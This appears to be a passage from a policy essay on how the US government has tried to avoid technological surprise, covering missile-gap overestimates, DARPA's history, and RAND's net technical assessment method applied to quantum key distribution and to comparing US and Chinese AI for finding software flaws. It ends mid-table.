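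Lyndon Johnson did as much as anyone in Congress to raise the alarm in 1957. In 1967, as president, he told an audience in Nashville that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about Soviet missiles were far off. He said the country had been building things it did not need.

### Whether the doctrine favors overestimates

A government that promises never to be surprised again gives its analysts a reason to exaggerate threats. If they miss a real threat, an investigation follows. If they warn of a threat that never appears, they can say that it was possible, or that American preparations discouraged it. Handel's point about canceled attacks explains why such claims are often hard to disprove. With nuclear weapons, the cost test also encourages exaggeration, because the possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense.

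Agencies often seem to correct one mistake by making the opposite one. After underestimating Soviet progress on the atomic bomb and the ICBM, they overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would build. In 2002, a year after failing to prevent the September 11 attacks, they judged that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but American troops found no such programs. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the analysts had relied on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his history of deception and his obstruction of UN inspectors. Analysts who expect deception can take a lack of evidence as proof that the enemy is hiding something.

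The doctrine's defenders can reply that losing a war because of an underestimate is worse than spending too much because of an overestimate. They can also argue, as Lehman does at length, that much of what the United States bought after Sputnik was useful anyway. In his account, the Pentagon sped up its Polaris missile submarine program, so patrols began in 1960 instead of about 1965, and new spending on science education supplied security programs with talent for four decades. He thinks the American "hyper-response" eventually strengthened Western economies enough to speed up the Soviet collapse.

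Polaris is the best evidence for this view. A missile on a submarine is hard to find and destroy, so it was worth having whether the Soviets had four ICBMs or 500. Livermore, which published the essay, also developed the warhead technology that made the faster schedule possible, so it is not a neutral source on the program's value. The economic argument is weaker, because Congress could have paid for science education without believing in a missile gap. Lehman himself writes that the costly response did not discourage Soviet adventures in Berlin and Cuba.

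Einstein's warning is a better case for the defenders. Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, so the Board's main example of a warning that deserved a faster response was largely a false alarm. Roosevelt was still right to act on it, because he could not have known how little the Germans had done and a German bomb would have been catastrophic.

On balance, the doctrine favors overestimates. These do less harm when the response is useful anyway or easy to reverse, and more when it threatens someone else, because a rival may arm against it. The official studies tend not to discuss this risk. In *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that a later Board study did not address whether its recommendations could have unintended consequences.

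Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that, after a surprise, reviewers also ask why officials did not heed the warnings or make contingency plans, since looking only for failures of warning lets policymakers escape blame. This would remove some of the pressure on analysts to protect themselves from blame, and reviewing false alarms with the same staff and publicity as surprises would remove more.

### A surprise with public evidence

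In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that could compete with leading American ones. Many policymakers in Washington had assumed that China could not build such a model at scale, partly because the United States restricted exports of the most advanced chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin treat R1 as an instructive case because it shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers. Papers, patents and commercial activity had shown Chinese laboratories' progress as it happened. A few weeks before releasing R1, DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on.

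They give two explanations, which concern different stages between signal and action. The first is that officials talked too rarely with researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture. The second is that American observers of China assumed progress always required better chips and did not imagine that Chinese engineers would find a way around the chip restrictions. The engineers did so by writing software closely fitted to the hardware they could get, an old technique that had fallen out of favor as computing power got cheaper.

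More contact with researchers, who knew both the technique and the papers, would have helped with both problems at little expense, but it might not have been enough. A policymaker who heard in 2024 that a Chinese laboratory was catching up would also have heard other experts say that the export controls were working, and would have had to decide whom to believe. Wohlstetter described the same problem, but this time nearly all the signals were available to anyone with an internet connection.

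### Recovering instead of predicting

If warnings are often wrong and leaders often ignore the right ones, a government might do better to prepare for surprises in general. In *On Flexibility* (2011), Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argued that armies should rely less on predicting an enemy's new weapon and more on recovering from it. This requires a doctrine that tolerates dissent, equipment and units that can do more than one job, commanders who improvise, and a quick way to spread lessons from the front.

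One of Handel's cases is chaff, which British bombers dropped over Hamburg in July 1943, blinding the radars that guided German guns and night fighters. The Germans soon sent fighters to hunt by sight over the burning targets. Later they fitted aircraft with a radar that the chaff did not jam, and by the following winter they were again shooting down British bombers in large numbers. That recovery makes it harder to accept Handel's view that Germany lost the air battle because it had refused to develop chaff itself.

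The National Research Council gave the Navy similar but more practical advice. Ships should have spare power and space so crews can add new equipment quickly. Forces should keep backup systems and radio frequencies in reserve, and exercises should include surprises, partly to teach sailors that most surprises have a workaround. But Paul Kaminski, then the Defense Science Board's chairman, told reporters that the Pentagon was falling "way short" in planning to operate without its usual networks and navigation aids, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Degraded Operations Prep Gets Poor Grade*.

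Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments assemble a trusted team of experts before a crisis, write and rehearse response plans, and decide in advance how officials will communicate with the public. They also want a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers to make them take unlikely events seriously. These measures cost much less than a missile program, and most of them are useful whatever the surprise turns out to be.

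Soldiers may recover from surprise more easily than governments do. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, volume II (John and Stein, 2010), includes a panel's judgment that the United States adapts well to surprise on the battlefield but poorly at the level of national strategy. The panel's example was Iraq, where senior leaders did not question their first assumptions until well into the war. A surprised battalion finds out within hours that its methods have failed, but a cabinet can go years without finding out that its own have.

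Recovery also depends on enough surviving the first attack, which is why nobody proposes it as the main defense against a nuclear attack. Even a surprise that kills no one can do permanent damage. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest that agencies rehearse now for quantum computers that could break today's encryption and expose old secrets. A rehearsal would help officials limit the harm, but it could not make a message secret again once an adversary had copied and decrypted it. To protect that message, its sender would have needed a forecast that prompted them to use stronger encryption years before the computer existed.

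## How ARPA tried to prevent surprise by building first

A government that cannot count on warnings can try to develop the surprising technology itself. In the United States this became ARPA's job, although officials founded the agency in 1958 to address more immediate problems.

### The directive of February 1958

Neil McElroy became secretary of defense five days after the Soviets launched Sputnik. He came from business and thought the Pentagon's main problem was management. The Army, Navy and Air Force ran competing space projects, and each neglected research that did not suit it. By November 1957 he had outlined a small agency that would report to him and take over such work. Herbert York, a physicist who became the agency's first chief scientist, remembered McElroy wanting someone to make sure important work got done even if it fit nobody's mission.

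The military services fought the plan, and so did Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Congress eventually authorized the research without naming the agency. The man who agreed to run ARPA's administration was promised another job in case the agency never opened.

McElroy created ARPA on February 7, 1958, with Directive 5105.15, which was about a page long. He put the agency inside his own office, had its director report to him, and let it sign contracts with companies and universities. Its task was to direct or carry out whatever advanced research projects he assigned. The directive contains no mention of surprise, Sputnik or the Soviet Union.

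Accounts of ARPA's first assignments differ. *Introduction*, Windham and Van Atta's opening chapter of a book on the agency, lists space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists solid rocket propellants instead of test detection. DARPA's list probably fits the first year better, since the test-detection program took shape only around 1959 and 1960. Space projects dominated ARPA's first full budget of about half a billion dollars.

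ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, left a $158,000 salary at General Electric for $18,000 at the agency. He believed McElroy had put him in charge of the country's space program, and he urged McElroy to read a staff paper proposing a military base on the moon. But Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to explore space, and NASA, founded later in 1958, took over much of ARPA's work. In 1959 York, who by then supervised all defense research, moved most of the military satellites to the services. Johnson left that November. ARPA expected about $150 million a year, and some of its staff thought it should close.

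According to Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, York later said that losing space "left room for all the other things" ARPA did. The loss also forced the agency to decide what it was for, and much of what people now admire as the DARPA model began as a plan for surviving that loss. Shortly before he left, Johnson sent McElroy a paper proposing that ARPA take research only far enough to show that a system was feasible, and leave its development to the services. That summer an Air Force reserve officer, Colonel O. G. Haywood, had advised ARPA to refuse to grow. He argued that a fixed budget would force it to cancel weak projects and hand over good ones quickly.

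### When preventing surprise became the mission

DARPA's 2009 *Strategic Vision* described preventing technological surprise as the agency's "original mission," but that was not the mission McElroy had written down, and the agency's early leaders did not agree that they had it. The description does fit the mood in 1958. Johnson talked about orbiting weapons and death rays, mostly to argue for enough research to guard against another Sputnik.

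General Austin Betts, who succeeded Johnson and ran ARPA in 1960, said in the mid-1970s that he could not remember treating the prevention of surprise as a serious task. He thought it was too vague to build a program on and called it "glory words" for impressing Congress. He thought ARPA's real strength was managing projects that the military services would otherwise have fought over.

Windham and Van Atta date the change to the early 1960s, when ARPA began a set of smaller programs in materials, computing and the behavioral sciences with the general aim of preventing surprise. They began under Jack Ruina, ARPA's first scientist-director, though he later said he had never believed in that mission. He argued that no enemy suddenly reveals a finished weapon that changes the strategic balance, and that at most an experiment comes as a surprise.

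Robert Sproull, who followed Ruina in 1963, did believe in guarding against surprise and called it "the heart of our mission." He worried that the Soviets might build something like a laser before Americans knew that lasers existed. He wanted ARPA to look for ideas that the services had rejected as too risky or that fell between the services' duties.

The phrase was therefore in use by the mid-1960s, but directors still disagreed about it. Eberhardt Rechtin returned to it in the late 1960s, though he later said that even a real surprise takes at least three years, and sometimes ten, to become militarily effective, which leaves time to counter it. His successor, Stephen Lukasik, believed in the idea less and less over time.

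George Heilmeier, DARPA's director, gave the fullest early statement of the doctrine in his 1976 article "Guarding against Technological Surprise," which opened Air University Review's *Technological Surprise* issue. He thought surprise usually came from one side recognizing what a technology could do and acting on it, rather than from owning a technology that nobody else had. His examples include the 88-millimeter gun, which Germany designed to shoot at aircraft but also used against tanks. He also blamed the Sputnik surprise on a government too rigid to respond to early warnings.

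Heilmeier listed seven ways to prevent surprise, and the first was to "get there first." He reasoned that the leader has the better weapon and can also make better sense of intelligence about a rival's research. Such intelligence usually arrives in fragments, and people who have already built something similar are more likely to understand them. For example, an analyst who sees an oddly shaped Soviet antenna will learn more from it if an American engineer has tried to build one like it.

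The other six steps concern what to do when building a technology first fails or is not enough. Heilmeier wanted intelligence to reach the right people in time for them to use it. The military should have several ways of doing any vital job, as it did with missiles, bombers and submarines, so that one enemy invention could not defeat them all. It should also have a routine for responding to surprises and train its forces to change tactics. Finally, he wanted closer contact between engineers and commanders, and between defense scientists and their colleagues in industry and universities.

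He thought a democracy had to concentrate on preventing surprise because it could seldom surprise anyone else. Congress and the press argued openly about new American aircraft years before they could affect a war. Yet DARPA was then paying for the first stealth aircraft, which the government hid from the public for more than a decade.

Heilmeier's mission still did not become the agency's formal one. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (1995) gave the agency primary responsibility for maintaining American technological superiority over potential adversaries. Its 2013 replacement, which has the same title, kept that aim in almost the same words. Neither directive mentions surprise. Maintaining superiority is a different goal from preventing surprise, because a country can lead in most technologies and still be unprepared for one that its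 rival has used well.

By 2009, DARPA's public statements described creating surprise for adversaries as an evolution of its mission to prevent surprise at home. Its current wording puts "create" before "prevent". So the agency did attribute a later interpretation of its mission to its founding. ARPA was created because of Sputnik, but the idea that it should respond by preventing surprise came later.

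### How a program works

ARPA has never run laboratories of its own. In 1958 Johnson could have taken over two, including the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, but an adviser warned him that administering them would burden the agency. Instead, ARPA usually had an office in one of the services sign and supervise its contracts. This let about 70 professionals at headquarters direct hundreds of millions of dollars of research. One early result was TIROS, a weather satellite that ARPA started in 1958 and NASA took over in 1959. DARPA says the project helped define how it brings together people from the services, other agencies and contractors.

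DARPA now has about 100 program managers and hires most of them for three to five years. According to Windham and Van Atta, a manager proposes a program on a hard technical problem and, once the agency's leaders approve it, invites outside teams to apply for funding. The program usually costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years. It often pays several teams to try different approaches, since nobody knows at the start which will work. Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

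DARPA's programs aim to find out what is possible. Van Atta lists several things the agency may not know at the start: how the underlying effect works, what anyone could do with it, how much it would cost to find out, and how a new device would change the way its users operate. A team can answer some of these questions even if it fails to build the device. A successful program normally ends with a demonstration that convinces skeptics, which a military service or a company then has to turn into something people can use.

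Many ideas stall after DARPA demonstrates them. The military service sees an unproven device that would disrupt its plans, and wants DARPA to spend more money removing the risk. DARPA wants to stop, because continuing old projects leaves less money for new ones. Drones weren't widely adopted until more than a decade after DARPA had shown what they could do, even though senior Pentagon officials gave them special attention. In *Technology Transfer at DARPA*, Havelock and Bushnell found that program managers thought most about moving ideas from first studies to demonstrations within their own programs. That is a problem for a doctrine of preventing surprise, because the military is still unprepared if it sees a demonstration but buys nothing.

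### Missile defense, test detection and stealth

ARPA's largest program of the 1960s, Defender, shows how research can reveal what a rival could do. Its official subject was defense against ballistic missiles. To shoot down a warhead, a defender must tell it apart from the decoys and debris falling with it through the atmosphere, so ARPA paid for powerful radars and careful measurements of objects reentering from space. The same measurements showed which decoys would fool a Soviet defense.

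This second use gradually became the main one. One official who had worked on Defender later said that devices for getting American missiles past Soviet defenses were the real reason for about half the program. He doubted that the United States could ever field a very effective system for picking out warheads. But the research had taught him what the Soviets would need to do to stop an American attack, and he thought that knowledge alone was worth the money. This was Heilmeier's argument for reaching a technology first, and it held even though ARPA had not produced a working defense.

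Vela, the program for detecting nuclear tests, had a different purpose. Officials already knew that the Soviet Union could build and test nuclear weapons, but they needed to know whether it had tested one, where, and whether it could do so in secret. ARPA developed satellites to detect explosions in space and in the atmosphere, and ground instruments to detect seismic waves from underground explosions. Researchers also had to measure natural radiation and flashes of light around the world so that they could distinguish them from nuclear explosions in the satellite data.

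Vela's new sensors helped the United States monitor the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They made Soviet nuclear tests harder to hide and gave American leaders more confidence in signing an agreement with a government they did not trust. Despite his doubts about surprise, Ruina thought an agency like ARPA had been essential for both Vela and missile defense.

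Stealth is the best example of building first. In the 1970s DARPA paid for studies of how the Soviet Union and its allies had positioned their forces against Western Europe, and of how technology might offset their larger numbers. One answer was an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Air Force had little interest in a slow plane that maneuvered poorly and could fly only at night. DARPA had industry build a test aircraft anyway, Have Blue, which performed well enough to persuade Pentagon leaders to pay for a combat version, the F-117A.

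The theory behind stealth came from the Soviet Union, not from secret American science. The United States built a stealth aircraft first because DARPA, which had no air force of its own, was willing to pay for a plane that pilots did not want, and because senior officials protected the project until it was ready. This fits Heilmeier's claim that recognizing a technology and acting decisively on it matter more than owning it.

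Stealth surprised the Soviet Union, however, and it is less clear how much it protected the United States from surprise. The engineers who built it learned how a stealth aircraft might appear on radar and where its weaknesses were, which would have helped if the Soviets had built one too. But a rival can also learn from a successful demonstration that the technology works. Building first can therefore speed up the threat it is meant to prevent, especially when the technology is easy to copy.

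### AGILE and the problem of keeping score

ARPA's clearest failure was Project AGILE, which supported counterinsurgency in Vietnam and elsewhere from the early 1960s. William Godel, a senior ARPA official with an intelligence background, ran it largely as his own secret operation, and ARPA's directors knew little about its work. Windham and Van Atta call much of AGILE naive, poorly managed and amateurish. Lukasik, who considered it an embarrassment, closed it in the early 1970s and moved the parts worth saving to a new office.

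AGILE produced useful equipment. It tested the rifle that became the M-16, and it paid for radar that could detect intruders through foliage and for a very quiet surveillance plane. It failed more in its purpose and supervision than in its equipment. Godel's staff looked for quick answers to a war already under way, which is nearly the opposite of exploring what might surprise the country in ten years. Secrecy made these problems worse by keeping out the scientists who could have criticized the work.

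A later failure cost much more. At the end of the 1990s DARPA and the Army began the Future Combat System, an ambitious plan to use robots in ground warfare. The Army rushed it into procurement before the technology was ready, and a secretary of defense canceled it after the government spent about $20 billion.

Failures like these do not prove that the approach is wrong. Sproull said that nobody could spend money to ward off surprise without making "mistake after mistake," and a DARPA whose programs all succeeded would be choosing problems that were too easy. But tolerance for failure makes the agency hard to judge, because it excuses programs that were poorly chosen as well as good ones that failed. ARPA often didn't check whether a failed program had been worth trying. In the early 1970s, when its leaders feared a congressional inquiry into Defender, staff and contractors assessed more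 than $1 billion of completed work in two days, mostly by intuition.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can know what surprises would have happened without ARPA. If the Soviet Union produced few shocks on the scale of Sputnik after 1958, ARPA may deserve some of the credit. But the Soviets may also have had nothing so surprising to reveal, or Ruina and Rechtin may have been right that large weapons take too long to deploy for anyone to be caught completely unprepared.

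The agency did not prevent every surprise. During the October 1973 war in the Middle East, Soviet-made SA-6 antiaircraft missiles proved far more effective against Israeli aircraft than the United States had expected. Heilmeier considered this a technological surprise, but praised American specialists for quickly working out how to counter the missile. Over the following years, DARPA developed stealth, partly in response to Soviet air defenses of this kind.

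The people who knew ARPA best disagreed about how well it had done. Ruina thought it had probably used its money better than the services had used theirs, but gave it about a C minus compared with what it could have achieved. Van Atta is much more enthusiastic, though his essay first appeared in a book marking DARPA's 50th anniversary. The case for the agency is strongest for specific results that can be traced to it, such as stealth and the Vela satellites. Its broader claim to have kept the country safe from surprise is almost impossible to test.

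### What the government learned by paying

The government paid for much of the country's most advanced research, so its officials heard about results early. Scientists with expensive ideas often had to explain them to someone in Washington before anyone could try them. This also helped protect ARPA against surprise, though its directors seldom described it as a method. Federal research spending rose faster and for longer after Sputnik than it had during the Second World War or the Korean War.

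Computing is the clearest case. In 1962 Ruina hired J. C. R. Licklider to run a new office for information processing. The Pentagon wanted better ways to command its forces, but Licklider had the broader aim of building computers that would respond to a person at once and help that person think. Most people at the time thought of computers as automatic calculators. "Man-Computer Symbiosis," a paper Licklider wrote in 1960, had described the partnership he wanted between people and computers.

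Over the next decade, he and the office's later directors paid universities and companies to develop the pieces. They funded computer graphics, early work on artificial intelligence, and time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. They also funded the ARPANET, a network that connected research computers in different places and became the basis for the internet. ARPA ran the network until 1975, when the Defense Communications Agency took it over.

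Managers of this work could see where computing was going years before the public could. To win a contract, researchers had to say what they thought they could build. Managers could compare proposals from competing groups, watch unfinished machines run, and hear about failures that nobody would publish. Sproull said ARPA's staff were on first-name terms with leading researchers across the country and could get expert advice with a phone call. He thought these contacts, along with money for good people, gave the agency a fair chance of avoiding the kind of scientific surprise he feared.

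ARPA's knowledge of the technologies it funded was far from complete. Its small staff could not read all the reports it paid for, and managers who understood a field usually left within a few years. ARPA also could not foresee everything people would do with a technology. The ARPANET's sponsors wanted researchers to share computers and data, but the network's most important effects turned out to be civilian. Still, the Pentagon was all but certain to know that the network existed, how it worked and who was building it, because it had ordered the network.

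The same arrangement gave officials some control over a project's future. They could continue it, end it, pass it to a military service or, as with stealth, make it secret. They had no such control over a foreign rival's projects. Intelligence agencies had to learn about Soviet rockets from photographs and stray remarks, while ARPA could ask its own contractors.

Heilmeier's advice to get there first therefore rested on an assumption he had no reason to spell out in 1976, that the American government would know if Americans got there first. That was usually true when the government was the customer. But a company that trains a frontier model with private money does not have to persuade a program manager that the model is possible, and it can finish the work before anyone at the Pentagon has heard of it.

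## How net technical assessment compares national capabilities

A net assessment compares two rivals by considering what each would do and how the other could respond. A net technical assessment does this for a single technology. The United States may know exactly what a rival has built, either from intelligence or because an American laboratory built the same thing first, and still not know which country is better off. That depends on how each side would use the technology and how the other could counter it.

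### What "net" adds

Andrew Marshall developed much of net assessment at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In 1966 he complained that most attempts to measure military power just counted soldiers and weapons, which revealed little about how one country's forces would fare against another's. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024), a RAND report for the Pentagon, adapts his approach to technology.

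They point out that countries seldom counter a weapon with the same kind of weapon. Defenders stop missiles with missile defenses and malware with better security. Analysts should therefore compare each country's missiles with the other's missile defenses. Marshall thought the Pentagon mistakenly bought weapons to match its opponents' instead of countering them, and he called this "symmetry syndrome." If an opponent bought bombers, the United States tended to buy more bombers instead of more air defenses.

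Comparisons of this kind do not produce a ranking of countries. If country A's forces are superior to B's, and B's are superior to C's, A's may still not be superior to C's, because each pair of countries would fight differently. Which country's forces are superior can also depend on the place and the kind of conflict.

Analysts also need to know how a rival makes decisions. In the 1950s Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, studied how the Soviet Union acquired its missiles, air defenses and nuclear weapons. Marshall concluded that Soviet forces resulted from many decisions by large bureaucracies over many years, and that analysts would predict them badly if they imagined they were the work of a single rational planner.

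Marshall wanted net assessments to diagnose a situation without recommending what to do, because he thought analysts who had to produce a recommendation might distort the evidence to fit it. The warning office that the Defense Science Board proposed in 2009 would have done both the diagnosis and the recommending. Marshall's rule protects the analysis, but it makes a net assessment easier to ignore, since no one has to accept or reject a proposal.

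### The offices that made the comparisons

In 1971 President Nixon, unhappy with how his intelligence and defense analysts worked together, set up a net assessment group under Marshall at the National Security Council, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The group moved to the Pentagon in 1973 and became the Office of Net Assessment, which Marshall ran until January 2015. The director advised the secretary of defense and compared the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Office of the Director of Net Assessment*.

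The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Andrew Krepinevich, a defense analyst who once worked there, credits it with anticipating China's military challenge to the United States several decades in advance. Its critics thought it had drifted from its purpose. When it closed, Senator Chuck Grassley said "Praise the Lord" and welcomed the savings (Fox News, 2025).

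Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment on March 13, 2025. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), he told Pentagon managers to reassign the civilian staff, send military staff back to their services and cancel the office's contracts. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the same day that the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

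Hegseth seems to have brought the office back, but with less standing. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* describes the closure as temporary and the restored office's budget as smaller. It cites a Washington Post article of October 24, 2025, in whose headline Hegseth "restores, downgrades" the office. Yet the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which is current to June 2026, still lists the director's position as abolished and names no one who held it after March 2025. Both accounts can be right if the Pentagon again has some net assessment staff but no director who reports to the secretary.

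Comparing individual technologies was the job of a different part of the Pentagon. After Sputnik, the government created the post of director of defense research and engineering, which York held in 1959. A Defense Science Board task force still considered the director responsible for helping the department avoid technological surprise in *The Roles and Authorities of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering* (2005). But it warned that the post had lost influence, and that the government and its contractors no longer owned or controlled most of the technology that mattered for defense.

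By the early 2020s, the research chief was an under secretary who oversaw an Office of Strategic Intelligence and Analysis. That office paid for the assessments RAND describes. RAND and its partners carried out 17 of them in 18 months, covering 14 technologies the Pentagon considered critical, including hypersonic missiles, biotechnology and AI.

It is unclear whether the research chief's staff have repeated these assessments since RAND published the method in 2024. In January 2026 Hegseth's office put DARPA and five other organizations under the department's chief technology officer, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The five include the Strategic Capabilities Office and offices for commercial technology, AI and investment. They mostly build, buy, finance or test technology, so the reorganization strengthened the part of the doctrine about building technology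 first but did not obviously help with comparing countries' capabilities.

### Measuring the technology and who leads in it

RAND's method has three main steps. Researchers first describe the state of the art and measure each country's standing. Workshop participants then work out what the technology would be good for. Finally, intelligence analysts review the draft.

Technical experts begin by dividing a broad field into three to twelve technologies. They pick those that could work within 20 years and would matter a great deal to the military. For each one, they judge how mature it is, how quickly it is improving and what might hold it back. This step depends heavily on the experts' choices, so RAND let people at later stages suggest technologies the experts had left out.

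To measure national standing, RAND searches databases of scientific papers and patents and calculates four figures for each country.

| Measure | What RAND counts | What it is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact publications | Papers among the 10% most cited in their year | Scientific output |
| Quality-adjusted patents | Patents, weighted by how many related filings cover the same invention | Technological output |
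| Organizational capacity | Organizations that publish papers or hold patents in the field | Breadth of the research base |
| Network density | How closely organizations collaborate, judged by shared authorship | Health of the research network |

A search for "quantum" returns many papers on quantum encryption, but also many unrelated ones. RAND asked experts to choose terms that would return as few irrelevant results as possible, so the searches probably missed some relevant work.

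In the quantum assessment, for example, China had 1,092 research units publishing in the field and 201 organizations with patents between 2016 and 2020. The United States had 523 and 59, and Germany had 248 and 7. RAND supplemented these figures with research on each country's industry and government programs.

Papers and patents appear well after the work they describe. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, and a paper needs time to collect citations. These delays matter less in a field that changes over decades. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that the figures leave out work that governments or companies keep secret.

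The count of organizations can also mislead because it is a reasonable sign of strength only in fields where many universities and firms contribute. In frontier AI, a few companies train the most capable models, so a country could have hundreds of active organizations and still lack a leading model.

### Deciding what the technology is good for

RAND assesses a technology's applications at a one-day workshop for engineers, military officers, strategists and regional experts. The participants hear about the technology and the national comparison, and then consider three scenarios: ordinary competition between great powers, hostile acts short of war against an American partner, and a major war. RAND chooses scenarios that matter to US strategy without first asking whether the technology would be useful in them, because someone who favors a technology could always invent a scenario in which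 it succeeds.

The participants propose uses for the technology in each scenario and score each use from 0 to 5 on two scales. The first scale measures military advantage, from none to a fundamental change in how American forces operate. The second measures how soon forces could have the technology, where 0 means it is physically impossible, 2 means 10 to 20 years, and 5 means someone could develop and field it in one to two years.

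When scores differ widely, the participants explain their reasons and vote again. Some disagreements come from different assumptions, such as whether the device would have to work on a moving ship. RAND records the disagreements that remain, which is more useful than an average alone. An average of 3 could mean that everyone gave a use 3, or that half the participants gave it 1 and the other half gave it 5.

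Several weeks later, intelligence analysts discuss the draft with the researchers in a two-hour video conference. They look for secret progress by a rival and for countermeasures it has or plans to buy. Without this kind of review, RAND analysts in the 1950s did not know that two Soviet bombers, the Bison and the Bear, had unreliable engines, and they overestimated how well the Soviet Union could carry out a nuclear attack.

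Each net technical assessment covers only one field, so it cannot show whether a technology from another field would do the same job better. For example, some participants in the workshop on hypersonic missiles wanted to discuss slower missiles that could carry out many of the same missions.

### China's lead in quantum key distribution

RAND illustrates the whole process with quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that lets users detect and discard an intercepted key before they rely on it.

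The experts first divided quantum science into computing, communications and sensors, and put key distribution under communications. The comparison of countries then showed China clearly ahead. Chinese researchers had published and patented more, and had sent keys over a 4,600-kilometer network that combined optical fiber with links between a satellite and the ground. A like-for-like comparison would have stopped at China's lead, which seemed to justify an American program to catch up.

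The workshop participants looked for ways to use the technology to protect messages between friendly forces, and gave those uses low scores. The technology prevents an enemy from secretly reading a signal but not from disrupting it, and disruption was a major problem in many of the most important missions. Forces could also do without the technology by giving both ends of a link the same secret key in advance. RAND concluded that China led in a technology that would have little effect on US strategic priorities in the near or medium term.

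This is a persuasive argument against matching every foreign lead, but the case was an easy one. RAND chose a finding it could discuss openly because others had already published similar ones. The National Security Agency does not support using the technology to protect national security systems, and in 2019 the Defense Science Board had judged it unready for military use. The example shows how the steps fit together, but not whether the method can find something specialists would otherwise miss.

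The result also depends on which scenarios are used. Links between moving forces in wartime are a hard test for quantum key distribution. If China mainly wanted to keep American intelligence from reading government messages sent over fixed cables, jamming would matter less and the technology might be worth more. Protecting those messages could deprive the United States of warning, though it would not help China win a battle.

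### Comparing AI that finds software flaws

The same steps could help compare how well the United States and China can use AI to find flaws in software. Attackers can use these flaws to break into computers, but defenders can use the same AI to find and fix them first.

Analysts describing the state of the art would need to assess several abilities separately. A model might find a flaw when it has a program's source code but fail when it has only the compiled program. It might find flaws without being able to exploit them, or write repairs that break something else. Useful measures would include the share of known flaws that a model finds, how many of its reports are false, what it costs to find each confirmed flaw and how much human help the model needs.

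National standing is harder, because much of the evidence is private. The table shows where analysts would have to look.

| What to compare | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the best released models | Public tests | Public tests |
| Skill of the best unreleased models | Company figures or government tests | Intelligence |
| Cost of searching large amounts of software | Public prices for released models, company figures for the rest | Public prices for released models, intelligence for the rest |
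| Who already uses the best models | Company records | Some public evidence, otherwise intelligence |
| Research base | Papers and patents | Papers and patents |
| How quickly defenders fix flaws | Partly public, otherwise records of software makers and users | Partly public, otherwise intelligence |

The Pentagon can use its own records to assess American missiles or submarines, but not American frontier AI. An analyst in Washington can download and test a Chinese open-weight model the day it comes out, but needs a company's cooperation to learn what an unreleased American model can do.

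These gaps could bias the result. If analysts used secret intelligence to compare China's best unreleased models with only the American models on sale, they would make the United States look weaker than it was. Officials could then wrongly conclude that the country was behind, as they did with Soviet missiles. Leaving out unreleased models on both sides would be fairer, but it would ignore the capabilities most likely to cause surprise.

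To assess applications, analysts would have to compare each country's attackers with the other's defenders. A simple way to do this is to estimate

exposed flaws = flaws the rival can find × share that defenders do not fix in time.

Suppose American AI can find 1,000 serious flaws in software that China depends on, while Chinese AI can find 600 in software that the United States depends on. If Chinese defenders fix 80% of their flaws in time and American defenders fix only 30%, China has 200 exposed flaws and the United States has 420, even though the United States has the better AI. In this case, American hospitals and power companies might benefit more from faster repairs than from a better model.

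A real comparison would be more complicated. The two countries use some of the same software, so a repair made in one can protect the other. A single flaw in a widely used system can also matter more than hundreds elsewhere. The scenarios would help analysts decide which flaws matter, since a rival may want to read email secretly in peacetime but stop trains or cut off electricity in a war.

Experts would probably disagree about all of this, especially whether a model that does well on a test could break into a defended network. Another round of voting might clarify why, but an experiment on a realistic network would provide better evidence.

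RAND's scale for timing is also too coarse for frontier AI. A model that attackers could use next week and one they could use in 18 months would both get the top score of 5. The difference might hardly matter for hypersonic missiles, but for software it could affect whether defenders have time to make repairs.

The study could go out of date just as quickly. RAND's researchers prepare for months before a workshop, then wait several weeks for the intelligence review. By then, a company may have trained a better model. Schmid and colleagues recommend checking old findings against new developments and reassessing them when necessary. For AI, analysts could keep the parts that change slowly, such as the scenarios and the list of vital systems, and repeat the tests whenever a much stronger model appears. They could do this promptly for public models, but would need new figures from the companies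 each time for unreleased American ones.

### A proposed office for technology

A year before Hegseth's order, *Mind the Gap* (2024), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for a separate Office of Technology Net Assessment. It praised the Pentagon's existing office but argued that the office looked at technology mainly for its effects on the US military and had to divide its attention between technology and many other subjects. The new office would have studied long-term competition in technology, including its effects on the economy. The article cited semiconductors, 5G mobile networks and biotechnology as fields where the government had lacked this kind of analysis.

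The case for a broader office is strong for AI that finds software flaws, since many of the likely targets are civilian systems that the Pentagon does not run. But private companies do much of the work in all of these fields, and a new office would have needed either their cooperation or a legal power to demand their data.

The government appears never to have created the office that CNAS proposed. Thirteen months after the proposal, Hegseth ordered the closure of the office that had inspired it.

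## What changes when the developer is a domestic company

The United States built its defenses against technological surprise with the Soviet Union in mind. They rest on five assumptions about the rival, which were so obvious at the time that few officials needed to write them down. The table shows whether each one holds for an American company that trains frontier models.

| Assumption | Soviet Union | American AI company | Does it still hold? |
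|---|---|---|---|
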